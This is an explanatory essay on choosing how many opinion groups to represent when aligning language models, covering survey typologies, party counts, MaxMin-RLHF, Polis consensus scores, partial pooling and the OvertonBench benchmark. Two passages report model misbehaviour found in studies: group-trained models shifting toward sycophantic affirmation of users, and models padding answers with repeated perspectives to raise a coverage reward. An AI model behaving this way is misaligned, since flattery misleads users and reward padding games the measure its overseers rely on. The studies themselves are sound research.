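Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, used a different method to arrive at two groups. They took eight questions from a 2016 American survey, linked people who gave similar answers, and removed the links that bridged different parts of the network until it broke apart. It first split into groups of 41 and 2,673 people. Because the smaller group was less than 5 per cent of the size of the larger, their rule was to divide the larger one again. This produced groups of 1,818 and 855, which corresponded mostly to Democrats and Republicans.

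The rule suited the goal of finding the main political divide, and the 41 people may have had little in common besides unusual answers. A developer looking for minority viewpoints would need to examine those 41 people before excluding them.

### Counting parties

Dinkelberg and colleagues mention a simpler option, which is to use the number of parties people identify with as the number of groups. They note that this could miss divisions within parties. It also leaves open how to count parties of very different sizes. The usual measure is the effective number of parties, which the political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed in 1979:

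N = 1 / Σ p²

Here p is each party's share of the votes or seats. The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen voters support the same party. With N parties of equal size, that chance would be 1/N, so the formula gives the number of equal-sized parties that would produce the same chance.

For the blocs of 50, 40 and 10 people in the earlier example, the sum is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the effective number is about 2.38. Without bloc C it would be about 2.0. If bloc C split into two opposed groups of five, the effective number would rise only to 2.41. The formula usefully describes how concentrated a population is, but by design it gives small groups little weight. A developer who rounded the result to two viewpoints would leave the ten people in bloc C unrepresented.

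The formula can't be used to find groups either, since someone has to define them first. Wellcome, a health research foundation that uses the 2025 British segments, lists their shares as 12, 21, 9, 10, 20, 8 and 20 per cent. These give an effective number of about 6.1, which is close to seven because the sizes are fairly even. They may be even partly because k-means tends to avoid very small groups.

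The number of parties also depends on the electoral system. In *Political Parties* (1951), the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that elections that give each district's only seat to the candidate with the most votes tend to produce two main parties, while proportional representation tends to allow more. The mechanical reason is that a party whose supporters are a minority in every district wins few or no seats. The psychological reason is that voters who see this stop supporting the party and choose between the two that can win.

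Suppose the three blocs each have a party, and their supporters are spread evenly across 100 districts. Bloc C's party would win ten seats under proportional representation but none if each district elected one candidate. Its supporters might then switch to one of the larger parties, and a count of parties would fall from three to two even though no one's views had changed.

In Britain's 2024 general election, the effective number of parties was about 4.8 by votes but only 2.2 by seats. Some people vote tactically, so even the higher figure is an imperfect measure of opinion. Duverger's rule also has exceptions, because a small party can win seats if its supporters live close together, as the Scottish National Party has done.

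In *Electoral Institutions, Cleavage Structures, and the Number of Parties* (1997), Octavio Amorim Neto and Gary Cox compared countries and found that the number of parties depended on social diversity as well as electoral rules. Diverse societies had many parties mainly where the rules gave small parties a chance. A count of parties is therefore better evidence of divisions in opinion under proportional representation than in the United States. But no typology can predict the parties that different rules would produce. The journalist Damon Linker observed that a multiparty America would not necessarily divide along the lines of Pew's 2026 groups.

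### People without organised opinions

All these counts assume that people have opinions stable enough to group. Philip Converse, an American political scientist, challenged this assumption in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). When interviewers asked people what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates, fewer than 12 per cent drew even loosely on a liberal or conservative outlook. Most spoke of benefits to particular groups, good or bad times, or matters unrelated to policy. Converse also measured how closely people's positions on one domestic issue matched their positions on another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average association was 0.53 among candidates for Congress and 0.23 among the public.

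Converse's most troubling evidence came from interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If people gradually change their minds, their answers should differ more after four years than after two. But answers about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business matched about as well four years apart as two years apart. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on the question, while the rest answered more or less at random. A clustering method would still assign the people who answered this way to groups.

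Later researchers disputed how much of this instability lay in people's minds. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of it came from vague questions, which can lead a person with a steady view to choose different answers on different days. *The Strength of Issues* (2008), by Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder, showed that people's positions look far more stable when researchers average many questions on the same subject. If any two answers on a subject correlate at 0.4, people's averages over ten questions on one occasion will correlate at about 0.87 with their averages on another.

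Averaging also helps typologies, because they place people by many answers at once. But Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney found in 2019 that stable opinions are concentrated among people who know which positions go with which party. Converse's problem therefore seems to be smaller than he thought for the public as a whole, but still serious for people who pay little attention to politics. Young and colleagues' results support this, since American opinions on different issues fit together more closely now than in 1988.

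The recent typologies support this concern about disengaged people. Pew left many of them out when forming its groups because their views followed less common patterns. More in Common says its Sceptical Scrollers, a tenth of the British public, are less united in their core values than other segments, and describes many of their political views as "inchoate". Their main common traits are distrust of mainstream media and a lack of interest in politics. The category is useful to a campaign that wants to reach these people, but a model asked for their view on tax policy would have to invent one.

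### What a developer can borrow

The questions may be the most useful part of a typology for an AI developer. Pew has refined its questions over nearly 40 years, and both Pew and NatCen publish the wording and how they coded the answers. In *About the Political Typology* (2026), Pew Research Center promised to release the core data in late 2026, which would let anyone test whether seven or eleven groups fit as well as nine. Few AI developers publish enough about their preference data to allow a similar check.

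The groups themselves transfer less well, because each set describes only one country. More in Common left Northern Ireland out of its 2025 segments because it judged that a UK-wide scheme could not explain the division between unionists and nationalists there. A chatbot with users in a hundred countries would face this problem many times over. Even within one country, a large sample can underrepresent some groups. Climate Outreach, which worked on the 2020 British survey, reports that ethnic minorities made up 5 per cent of the sample but 13 per cent of the population.

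The researchers also chose their questions to explain politics. Someone's views on immigration and the size of government may reveal little about how they want a chatbot to talk about grief, disciplining a child or a medical choice. Members of the same political group could disagree about this and agree with members of an opposing group.

Groups can be a poor guide to their members' views, even on political questions. Kiley and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the Pragmatic and Polite Right think abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. A model that gave this group a single position on abortion would misrepresent close to half of its members, whichever position that was. Pew's quiz also doesn't account for how much people care about each issue, so, as Pew explains, someone with strong feelings about one or two issues may land in a different group from people who share them.

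A developer can test whether a typology is useful before relying on it. Participants could answer the typology's questions and then choose between chatbot responses on many topics. The groups would be worth using on topics where knowing a person's group improves predictions of their choices. The developer could use the same data to check whether nine groups predict those choices better than four.

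## What is lost when there are too few groups

Suppose a developer divides the 100 people in the invented population into only two groups, one of which combines the ten people in bloc C with the 40 in bloc B. Statement Y is supported by 36 people in bloc B and one in bloc C, so support in the combined group is 74 per cent, although it is 10 per cent in bloc C. With everyone in a single group, support is 82 per cent.

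A developer who adopts any statement with majority support in every group would adopt Y with one or two groups, but reject it with three. Support for statement X is 70 per cent however the developer divides people, so looking at X alone would not reveal the problem.

When two blocs of different sizes are merged into one group, the merged figure is always less accurate for the smaller bloc. The error for each bloc is the other bloc's share of the group times the difference between the blocs. Blocs B and C differ by 80 points on Y, and bloc C makes up a fifth of the merged group, so the merged figure is off by 0.8 × 80 = 64 points for bloc C and 0.2 × 80 = 16 points for bloc B.

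Comparing a model with the whole population won't reveal such errors. In the example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model that swapped two groups' figures, 80 and 20 per cent, still matched the population because its errors cancelled. The same can happen with groups of unequal size. A model that predicts that 80 per cent of blocs A and B and everybody in bloc C will agree with Y matches the population's 82 per cent exactly but is wrong about bloc C by 90 points.

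Averaging can hurt more than a small minority of people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer nuanced caveats. It also notes that one user can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If three unrelated questions each split people 60 to 40, only 22 per cent of people are in the majority on all three.

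### One reward model and the max-min rule

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied this reasoning to reward models. With ample data, a single reward model learns the weighted average of the groups' preferences. They prove that its parameters must differ from those of a group's own reward model by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of the other groups, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe a response. The factor 1 − η is the same one that made bloc C's error larger than bloc B's. A second theorem carries the error through to the finished language model, which must serve the group worse than a model tailored to it would. (Chakraborty and colleagues thank two readers for finding a bug in an earlier proof of the first result.)

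The theorem, presented as an impossibility result, shows only that a single reward model must be somewhat wrong about any group whose preferences stand out, including a majority. It doesn't show that the error is always large enough to matter.

Their remedy is the max-min rule, which picks the policy whose worst-off group fares best. A policy here is the language model's way of responding. The rule follows an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In practice it works like this:

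1. Choose a number of groups and train a reward model for each by expectation-maximisation, placing each person wholly in the group whose reward model best predicts their choices.
2. Work out the average reward that each group gets from the current language model, and find the lowest.
3. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
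4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. A different group may now be the worst off.

In the first experiment, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated preferences favoured positive reviews and one-fifth favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced reviews that were positive but long, while the max-min rule produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy test because a review can be both positive and short.

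In the second experiment, the researchers used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model, and had GPT-4 simulate users with one of two sets of preferences. They trained a single reward model on different mixes of the two groups' preferences and tested how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
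| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority outnumbered the minority by only two to one, the reward model was no more accurate for the minority than guessing, which would be right half the time. More lopsided mixes made it only a little worse.

GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. Across three pairs of groups, single-reward models trained on ten-to-one mixes won 45 to 46 per cent of the time by the minority's standards. The max-min models won 56 to 60 per cent, and did slightly better by the majority's standards too. However, the max-min models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Single-reward models trained on equal numbers won 52 to 54 per cent by the second group's standards, so the max-min advantage with equal groups is between two and eight points. With only 50 prompts, differences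 of that size could be chance. The experiments are good evidence that one reward model can fail a minority, but they provide little evidence about whether the max-min rule protects a small one.

### When the minority is small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reran the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The max-min rule brought the two groups near parity only once the minority made up about 20 per cent of the population. The minority's reward model learns only from the minority's judgments, so when those judgments are few, it estimates the minority's preferences poorly, and the max-min rule then optimises for that poor estimate.

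Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning a shared set of features from everyone's judgments, then learning only a few weights for each group from that group's judgments. They tested this on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. Both groups wanted correct answers to the mathematics problems, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the average score of the finished models by the minority's standards.

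| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small, and on the mathematics problems it did slightly worse when the minority was 15 per cent or more. In both tests the researchers gave the two groups something in common, such as a preference for correct answers. A minority that shares little with the majority would probably gain less from sharing features.

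Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set a more demanding standard than the max-min rule, which optimizes only for the worst-off group and so may give the others less than they could get. They aim to serve every group nearly as well as the best fixed mix of responses for that group would, even when groups overlap. Their method can do this because it varies its responses according to which groups a user belongs to.

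Distortion measures a group's shortfall. It is the satisfaction the group would get from its best fixed mix divided by the satisfaction it actually gets. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under a method that ignored groups. The guarantee on distortion is tightest when people in a group want the same thing. If nearly all of them share a favourite, distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate, but if the group combines people with opposing preferences, it can stay higher however many people take part. For the same accuracy, a group with 1 per cent of the population requires about ten times as many participants overall as a group with 10 per cent.

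### Groups that nobody named

The max-min rule and Brodkey and colleagues' method protect only the groups they are given as input. Suppose a developer must choose statement X or Y as a rule for a chatbot, and applies the max-min rule to the share of each group that agrees with each statement.

| Groups supplied | Lowest support for X | Lowest support for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 70% | 82% | Y |
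| A, and B with C | 70% | 74% | Y |
| A, B and C | 70% | 10% | X |

With two groups the rule works exactly as designed and still picks the statement that nine-tenths of bloc C reject. Naming bloc C changes the result, at a price: 12 fewer people out of 100 agree with X than with Y. (With a great many groups the rule runs into other trouble.)

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require naming groups or choosing how many there are. It starts with a pool of candidate reward models and shuffles all the recorded preferences. It then goes through the preferences in order, discarding the candidates that get each one wrong, until one candidate remains. It skips any preference that no remaining candidate satisfies. The process repeats with new shuffles to select more candidates. If everyone contributes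 the same number of preferences, one from bloc C comes first in a tenth of the shuffles, which gives a candidate that suits bloc C a chance to survive.

The supporting theorem assumes noise-free data. In real data, a careless click is as likely to come first as a sincere judgment, so the developer still has to work out which of the surviving candidates represent anyone's views.

### People who fit no group, or disagree with their own

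A longer list of groups can still leave people out. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer as members of 13 American groups would, each defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status alone. They rewrote 1,330 Pew survey questions as chat messages and used three methods to adapt four small open models to each group.

Zhao and colleagues dropped some respondents and merged others into larger groups to get enough respondents for each question. They put independents with the party they lean towards and removed respondents who lean towards neither, so the political models include nobody without a partisan preference. They also put divorced, separated and widowed people in one group. They acknowledge that a reader sees 13 groups but not the respondents who fit none of them.

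The omission matters because training affected the groups differently. The most effective method improved the match with every group's answers, but the gain was about six percentage points larger for Democrats than for Republicans, although Democrats already had the better match. The researchers also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. When given online posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong, models trained on Democrats' answers generally affirmed the writers more than before, while models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed them less. Across all seven measures of sycophancy, opposite shifts cancelled out so often that a simple average hid at least half of the movement. Nobody knows what the training would have done for people with no party preference, because no version of the model exists for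 them.

Representing each group by a single view can also hide disagreement among its members. Zhao and colleagues took each group's most common answer as its view and trained the models to prefer that answer to every alternative. If 55 per cent of a group choose one option and 45 per cent another, the training treats the second as an answer the group rejects. With three options, little more than a third of the group may have chosen the most common answer. The researchers acknowledge that this method discards disagreement within groups, but consider it acceptable for an assistant that takes one position per conversation. Adding groups would help only if the new divisions happened to separate the dissenters from the rest.

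Keeping one answer can even discard answers that most people accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's year of independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three answers and was judged by three people, who could accept any number of them. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers each had majority support, so keeping only one would have discarded at least one answer that most of the judges accepted.

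That figure is weaker evidence about groups than it seems. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study shows that picking a single winner leaves out acceptable answers, but it can't show that those answers belong to distinct communities.

### Answers nobody could choose

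Someone may belong to a well-defined group and still have their view left out because none of the available responses expresses it. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters for training. They had a language model act as a rater with one fixed aim, such as always choosing the more traditional response, and trained other models on its choices. When the responses came from ordinary sampling, even across 21 different models, the trained models beat their original versions little more often than chance. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four responses with diverse values, models fine-tuned on the rater's choices won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The rater's aim was the same in both cases, but the first set of responses gave it too little variety to choose from.

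Zhang and colleagues used the second approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries as their survey. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, participants chose among three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary one. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median participant made 67 comparisons. Developers can therefore see how people's choices differ on the same prompt and whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

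Asking for diverse values raised the share of sets that included a response emphasising economic and physical security from 30 per cent under ordinary sampling to 53 per cent, but nearly half of the sets still had none. A developer could let participants write their own answer, or at least say that none of the options fits.

### Reasons to leave a small group merged

A small cluster in the data may not reflect a shared view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators, like the survey respondents Converse studied, have no settled opinion, and that others interpret the question differently. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A developer who turned every pattern in such data into a group would treat some chance patterns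 as viewpoints. But if inconsistent annotators come mostly from one community, removing them could exclude that community's views.

Many datasets have too few labels per item to distinguish a minority view from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines hate speech labels, points out that when three people label each post, a two-to-one split may reflect different standards or one person's misreading. If a tenth of annotators hold a dissenting view, 27 per cent of three-person panels will include at least one of them. The same share of panels will include at least one mistake if every annotator instead errs one time in ten.

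Coarse groups also protect privacy. If a convener publishes that only one person in a group of ten agrees with Y, anyone who knows the group's members can guess nearly every member's answer. Merging blocs B and C makes that much harder. A system that treats groups differently also has to know which groups each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that developers could draw on users' settings and saved memory, which some people would rather not have used this way. Wu and Bodhwani add that finer divisions leave fewer respondents in each group and encourage unsupported assumptions about its members.

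Not every rare view has a claim to be represented. Some rest on a factual mistake, and others would require the model to help someone cause harm. Chua and colleagues, who want developers to preserve neglected answers, accept that a less common answer is not always valid. The max-min rule can't make this distinction. It would protect bloc C's opposition to Y just as firmly if Y were the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Somebody has to decide which objections count before applying the rule, and a group that is wrong about vaccines may still deserve a hearing on car-free streets.

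### Telling a minority from noise

The most useful evidence that dissenters form a bloc is that the same people reject related statements. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 reject one statement, and 100 reject another on a related subject. About ten people would reject both if the rejections were independent mistakes, but the number could be close to 100 if they came from a bloc.

Ghafouri and colleagues list other signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time and when the question is reworded, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what they do. People's answers can pass all these checks even if they understood the question differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, but will keep disagreeing with one who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Written reasons can expose such misunderstandings, and participants gave them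 for 44 per cent of the comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset.

A minority can be real even when it falls below the minimum size that BIC implies. If ten participants come from a bloc like C and only one agrees with Y, support in the wider bloc probably lies between 2 and 40 per cent, far below the 90 per cent in blocs A and B. This inference holds only if the developer identified the ten people by something other than their votes on Y, because low support in a group chosen for rejecting Y is not evidence about the wider bloc. The developer can get a more precise figure by recruiting extra people from the suspected minority, then reducing their weight to match the group's true share when describing the whole population.

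## What goes wrong when there are too many groups

Naming bloc C as a separate group protected its ten members from statement Y, but adding more groups is not always safer. Each new group changes how much people's votes count, and small groups can look different from one another even when their members think alike.

### The group consensus score

Polis, the consultation software, looks for statements that appeal across groups by using a group consensus score. It multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement:

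score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The three blocs give these results for statements X and Y:

| Groups | Score for X | Score for Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.70 | 0.82 | Y |
| A, and B with C | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 | 0.90 × 0.74 = 0.67 | Y |
| A, B and C | 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.34 | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.08 | X |

Scores are comparable only within a row. X's score drops from 0.70 to 0.34, even though its support is the same in every group, because each new group multiplies the score by another number below 1.

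Multiplying means that low support in any one group sharply lowers the overall score. With three groups, Y's score would rise only to 0.10 even if all 90 people in blocs A and B agreed with it. One more supporter in bloc C would double the score, while one more in bloc A would raise it by about 2 per cent. Y would overtake X if four more people in bloc C agreed with it.

The last row can be read in two ways. Either bloc C, a tenth of the population, has been protected from a statement that nine-tenths of its members don't accept, or it has blocked a statement that 82 per cent of the population support. Choosing X leaves 30 people with a statement they don't agree with, compared with 18 under Y. However, X's opponents make up the same share of every bloc, while half of Y's are in bloc C.

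The first reading is more persuasive if Y would mainly burden bloc C, for example by telling a chatbot to discourage a religious practice that only C's members follow. The second is more persuasive if Y affects everyone alike, as a rule on how a chatbot should respond to a medical emergency would. The score can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the shares of people who agree.

Smaller groups give more people the power to block a statement. With 100 groups of one person each, every factor is 0 or 1, so a single objection reduces a statement's score to zero. Polis softens this by adding two imaginary votes to each group, one agreeing and one not. A group of one then contributes 2/3 if its member agrees and 1/3 if they disagree, so each objection halves the score compared with agreement. This smoothing makes little difference for the three blocs, where X still leads 0.32 to 0.13.

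### Equal weight rewards splitting

A developer could average support across groups instead of multiplying it, and give each group the same weight. Blocs A and C would then each get a third of the weight. Since A has 50 members and C has ten, each member of C would count five times as much as a member of A. Average support would be 70 per cent for X and 63 per cent for Y.

If the software divides bloc A into two groups of 25 with identical opinions, A's share of the weight rises from a third to a half, and average support for Y rises to 70 per cent, level with X. Dividing A into three puts Y ahead by 74 per cent to 70. The group consensus score is harder to shift by splitting A, but if A became seven identical groups, Y would lead by 0.043 to 0.040.

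Voting theorists know a similar problem. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman described candidates as clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins.

The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it, so adding a near-copy of a losing option can make the original win. Suppose 60 people prefer a religious reply to a secular one and 40 prefer the secular one, so the religious reply wins. A developer then adds a slightly reworded copy of the secular reply, which everyone ranks just below the original. The religious reply gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and the original secular reply gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, so the secular reply wins. A reward model trained on ample comparisons ranks responses as the Borda count does, so a near-duplicate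 among the candidate responses could also change which one it ranks highest.

Tideman's clones are candidates and the copies of bloc A are groups of voters, but the remedy in both cases is meant to stop copying from changing the result. Weighting groups by size does this, because each half of A gets half of A's weight. But it also removes most of bloc C's protection. If the group consensus score raises each group's support to the power of its share of the population, Y leads again, by 0.72 to 0.70.

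Another option is to merge groups whose opinions are indistinguishable in the data, then give the remaining groups equal weight. This preserves bloc C's protection, and exact copies of A add no weight. Someone must still decide how similar two groups must be to merge, and an organised campaign could exploit that threshold in an open consultation by having its supporters vote in two slightly different patterns.

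### Small groups differ by chance

The max-min rule depends only on the figure for the worst-off group, so adding exact copies of groups doesn't affect it. But the rule is very sensitive to chance differences between groups.

Suppose 1,000 people each have an even chance of agreeing with a statement, and a developer assigns them at random to 50 groups of 20. The standard error (the typical chance error) of each group's support is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard errors below the mean. So support in the lowest group should be about 25 per cent, even though its members are no different from anyone else.

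| Groups | People in each | Standard error | Expected distance of lowest group below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.2 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 200 | 3.5 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 5 points | 8 points |
| 20 | 50 | 7 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 20 | 11 points | 25 points |

In the table, people's groups are assumed to be unrelated to their votes on the statement. If the groups were formed by clustering people on those same votes, they would look even further apart, because clustering puts people who voted alike together.

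A max-min rule can therefore choose the wrong statement. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing with one statement and, independently, a 55 per cent chance of agreeing with another. The rule picks the less popular statement about 3 per cent of the time with two groups of 500, but about a quarter of the time with 50 groups of 20. If a developer trains a language model by repeatedly raising the reward of the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, much of the training may go towards correcting a sampling error. One safeguard is to check whether the same group comes last in a second sample.

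Chance differences can also turn into stereotypes. In the example with 50 groups, measured support would be about 75 per cent in the group with the most and about 25 per cent in the group with the least. A developer who didn't allow for chance might describe the first group as firm supporters and the second as firm opponents. A steerable model asked to speak for the second group would then argue against the statement, and its users would wrongly believe that the two groups disagree.

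This danger increases when developers define groups by several attributes at once. Three party affiliations, two sexes, five ethnic categories and four age bands make 120 combinations, so a survey of 1,200 people would average ten in each. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how many people each group contains and comparing broad and narrow groups on the same questions. They also suggest testing models on questions that different groups answer alike, because a model that gives those groups different answers is amplifying stereotypes. They point to a measure called Cultural Divergence Preservation, which checks whether a model's simulated survey answers understate or exaggerate the differences between countries.

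### Partial pooling

A developer doesn't have to choose between trusting a small group's figure completely and merging the group into a larger one. Partial pooling moves each group's figure towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has provided less evidence:

adjusted figure = overall average + b × (group's figure − overall average)

b = V / (V + S)

Here V is the variance of the groups' true levels of support, which the developer estimates from all the groups together, and S is the variance due to sampling. When b is 1, the estimate for a group is its own figure, and when b is 0, it is the overall average.

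In the example with 50 groups, the groups differ by about as much as chance alone would produce, so the estimate of V is close to zero and every group's adjusted figure is around 50 per cent. If the groups' true support had a standard deviation of 10 points instead, V would be 100 and S would be 125, so b would be 0.44. A group that showed 25 per cent support would have an adjusted figure of 39 per cent.

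The method can also hide a real minority. Suppose 49 of the groups truly have 50 per cent support and the last has 10 per cent. Because most groups are alike, V is only about 31 and b is 0.2, so the last group's adjusted figure is about 41 per cent, which makes its members' clear opposition look like mild doubt. This happens because simple partial pooling assumes that groups follow a bell curve around one average, and under that assumption a single group far from the rest is unlikely.

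Recruiting more people from that group would help. With 200 members instead of 20, its adjusted figure would be about 21 per cent. The developer could also pool the group with others that gave similar answers to related questions, instead of with everybody. Wu and Bodhwani support partial pooling for sparse groups as long as developers state such assumptions.

### Three viewpoints or nineteen

OvertonBench, a test of viewpoint coverage by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, shows how much small groups can affect a published score. It has 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on subjects such as religion, relationships and raising children. About 60 of the 1,208 participants answered each question. Participants voted on one another's statements and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' answers represented their own perspective. A model covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate the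 model's answer at least 4 on average.

The number of viewpoints comes from a modified version of the Polis method:

1. Start with a ceiling of 10 or 20 groups.
2. Split off people who are far from the centre of every group, and merge groups that are very similar.
3. Repeat with 54 combinations of settings, including a minimum group size of one, three or five, and with five random starts for each combination.
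4. Keep the grouping with the highest silhouette.

The procedure found three viewpoints on trans rights and 19 on firing government workers, but the sizes of the groups suggest that Americans were not far more divided on the second question. The published coverage figures imply that the three groups on trans rights had 47 people, ten people and one person. On firing government workers, at least 12 of the 19 groups were single people, while four of the others contained 42 of the 59 participants. The procedure could reach 19 only by using the higher ceiling on the number of groups and allowing groups of one. On another question, it could just as well have used the lower ceiling or a minimum group size of five.

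On the 15 political questions, more than a quarter of the 144 viewpoints belonged to one person each. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that tiny groups are rare, which may still be true of the 60 questions as a whole.

The main score gives every viewpoint equal weight, so a viewpoint held by one person affects it as much as one held by many. On gay conversion therapy, the procedure found 13 viewpoints, 11 of which were held by one person each. Three models covered only the other two and scored 0.15, although 82 per cent of participants held one of those two. If the benchmark had left out groups of one, the same answers would have scored 1.00.

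A model can also score well while representing very few people. On a question about Russia as an ally, five models each covered four of the eight viewpoints and scored 0.50. Two of them covered viewpoints held by 51 of the 59 participants, while the other three covered viewpoints held by only four people.

Weighting viewpoints by the number of people who hold them fixes this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted score, and on it the answers about conversion therapy get 0.82 instead of 0.15. But a model can do well on the weighted score by serving the majority and ignoring everyone else, so neither score is enough on its own. Reporting both is more informative, especially if the benchmark also lists how many people hold each viewpoint.

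A group of one could represent millions of Americans, but we can't tell from a sample of 60. If one participant in 60 holds a view, the true share of Americans who hold it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 9 per cent.

In the first of two checks on the groups in the paper's latest version, from March 2026, people approved 85 per cent of the statements written by others in their own group and 49 per cent of those written by outsiders. This is some evidence that the larger groups share an outlook, though part of the difference arises because the same votes were used to form the groups. The check can't provide this evidence for groups of one, because they have no other members.

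The second check lowers the average rating a model needs to cover a viewpoint, from 4.0 to 3.6. The same three models ranked highest on the full set of questions each time. However, the paper doesn't test how the number of groups affects the scores. It reports that models covered slightly less of the range on questions with more viewpoints (a correlation of −0.17), but that compares different questions. A direct test would regroup the same votes with a minimum group size of three or five, or a lower ceiling, and recalculate every score. Newer models have replaced the eight tested, which came out in late 2024 and 2025, but this weakness would affect any model's scores.

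### Coverage without padding

A developer who measures only how many reasonable views an answer includes will reward the model for adding more. Wu and Bodhwani therefore propose two measures:

coverage = supported viewpoints in the answer / all supported viewpoints

validity = supported viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

Suppose people hold four viewpoints on a question. An answer that presents five viewpoints, including three of those four, has a coverage of 0.75 (three of four) and a validity of 0.6 (three of five). An answer that lists 12 and includes all four has perfect coverage, but its validity is only 0.33. Both measures depend on how the evaluator counted the original four. The evaluator must also count two phrasings of one position as a single viewpoint, or an answer could raise its validity by repeating itself.

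Padding has occurred in practice. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small open models to present many perspectives. They rewarded each answer for the share of reference perspectives it covered, and added a smaller reward for keeping its own perspectives distinct. When they removed the second reward, answers kept getting longer during training and repeated themselves more. On questions with ten reference perspectives, uniqueness fell from 98 to 90 per cent, while the score for matching the references barely changed.

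The reward for distinctness protects against clones by grouping perspectives that are too similar and counting each group once. But the reward can be too strong. When Fu and colleagues gave it the same weight as coverage, the score for matching the references on those questions fell from 42 to 32. Some minority views differ from a majority view in only one important detail, so a similarity test may wrongly group them with it.

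A language model wrote the original perspectives in the reference lists, and people then reviewed them. More than half of the lists contained redundant perspectives before Fu and colleagues filtered them. After removing duplicates, they used a language model to add perspectives until every situation had at least five. This gives a model more variety to learn from, but some situations may divide people into only two or three camps, and a model trained on these lists may learn to give five perspectives anyway.

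Fu and colleagues also tested their models on an adjusted version of OvertonBench. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.34 when simply prompted for several perspectives, and training raised its score to 0.43. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 with a prompt of that kind. These scores came from an AI judge instead of participants' own ratings, so they can't be compared with the original human study's averages of 0.35 to 0.41.

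The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as a viewpoint. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compares book reviews by people and by language models. It first groups similar sentences into "aspects", such as complaints about a plot, then uses k-means to sort each book's reviews into five perspectives by their mix of aspects.

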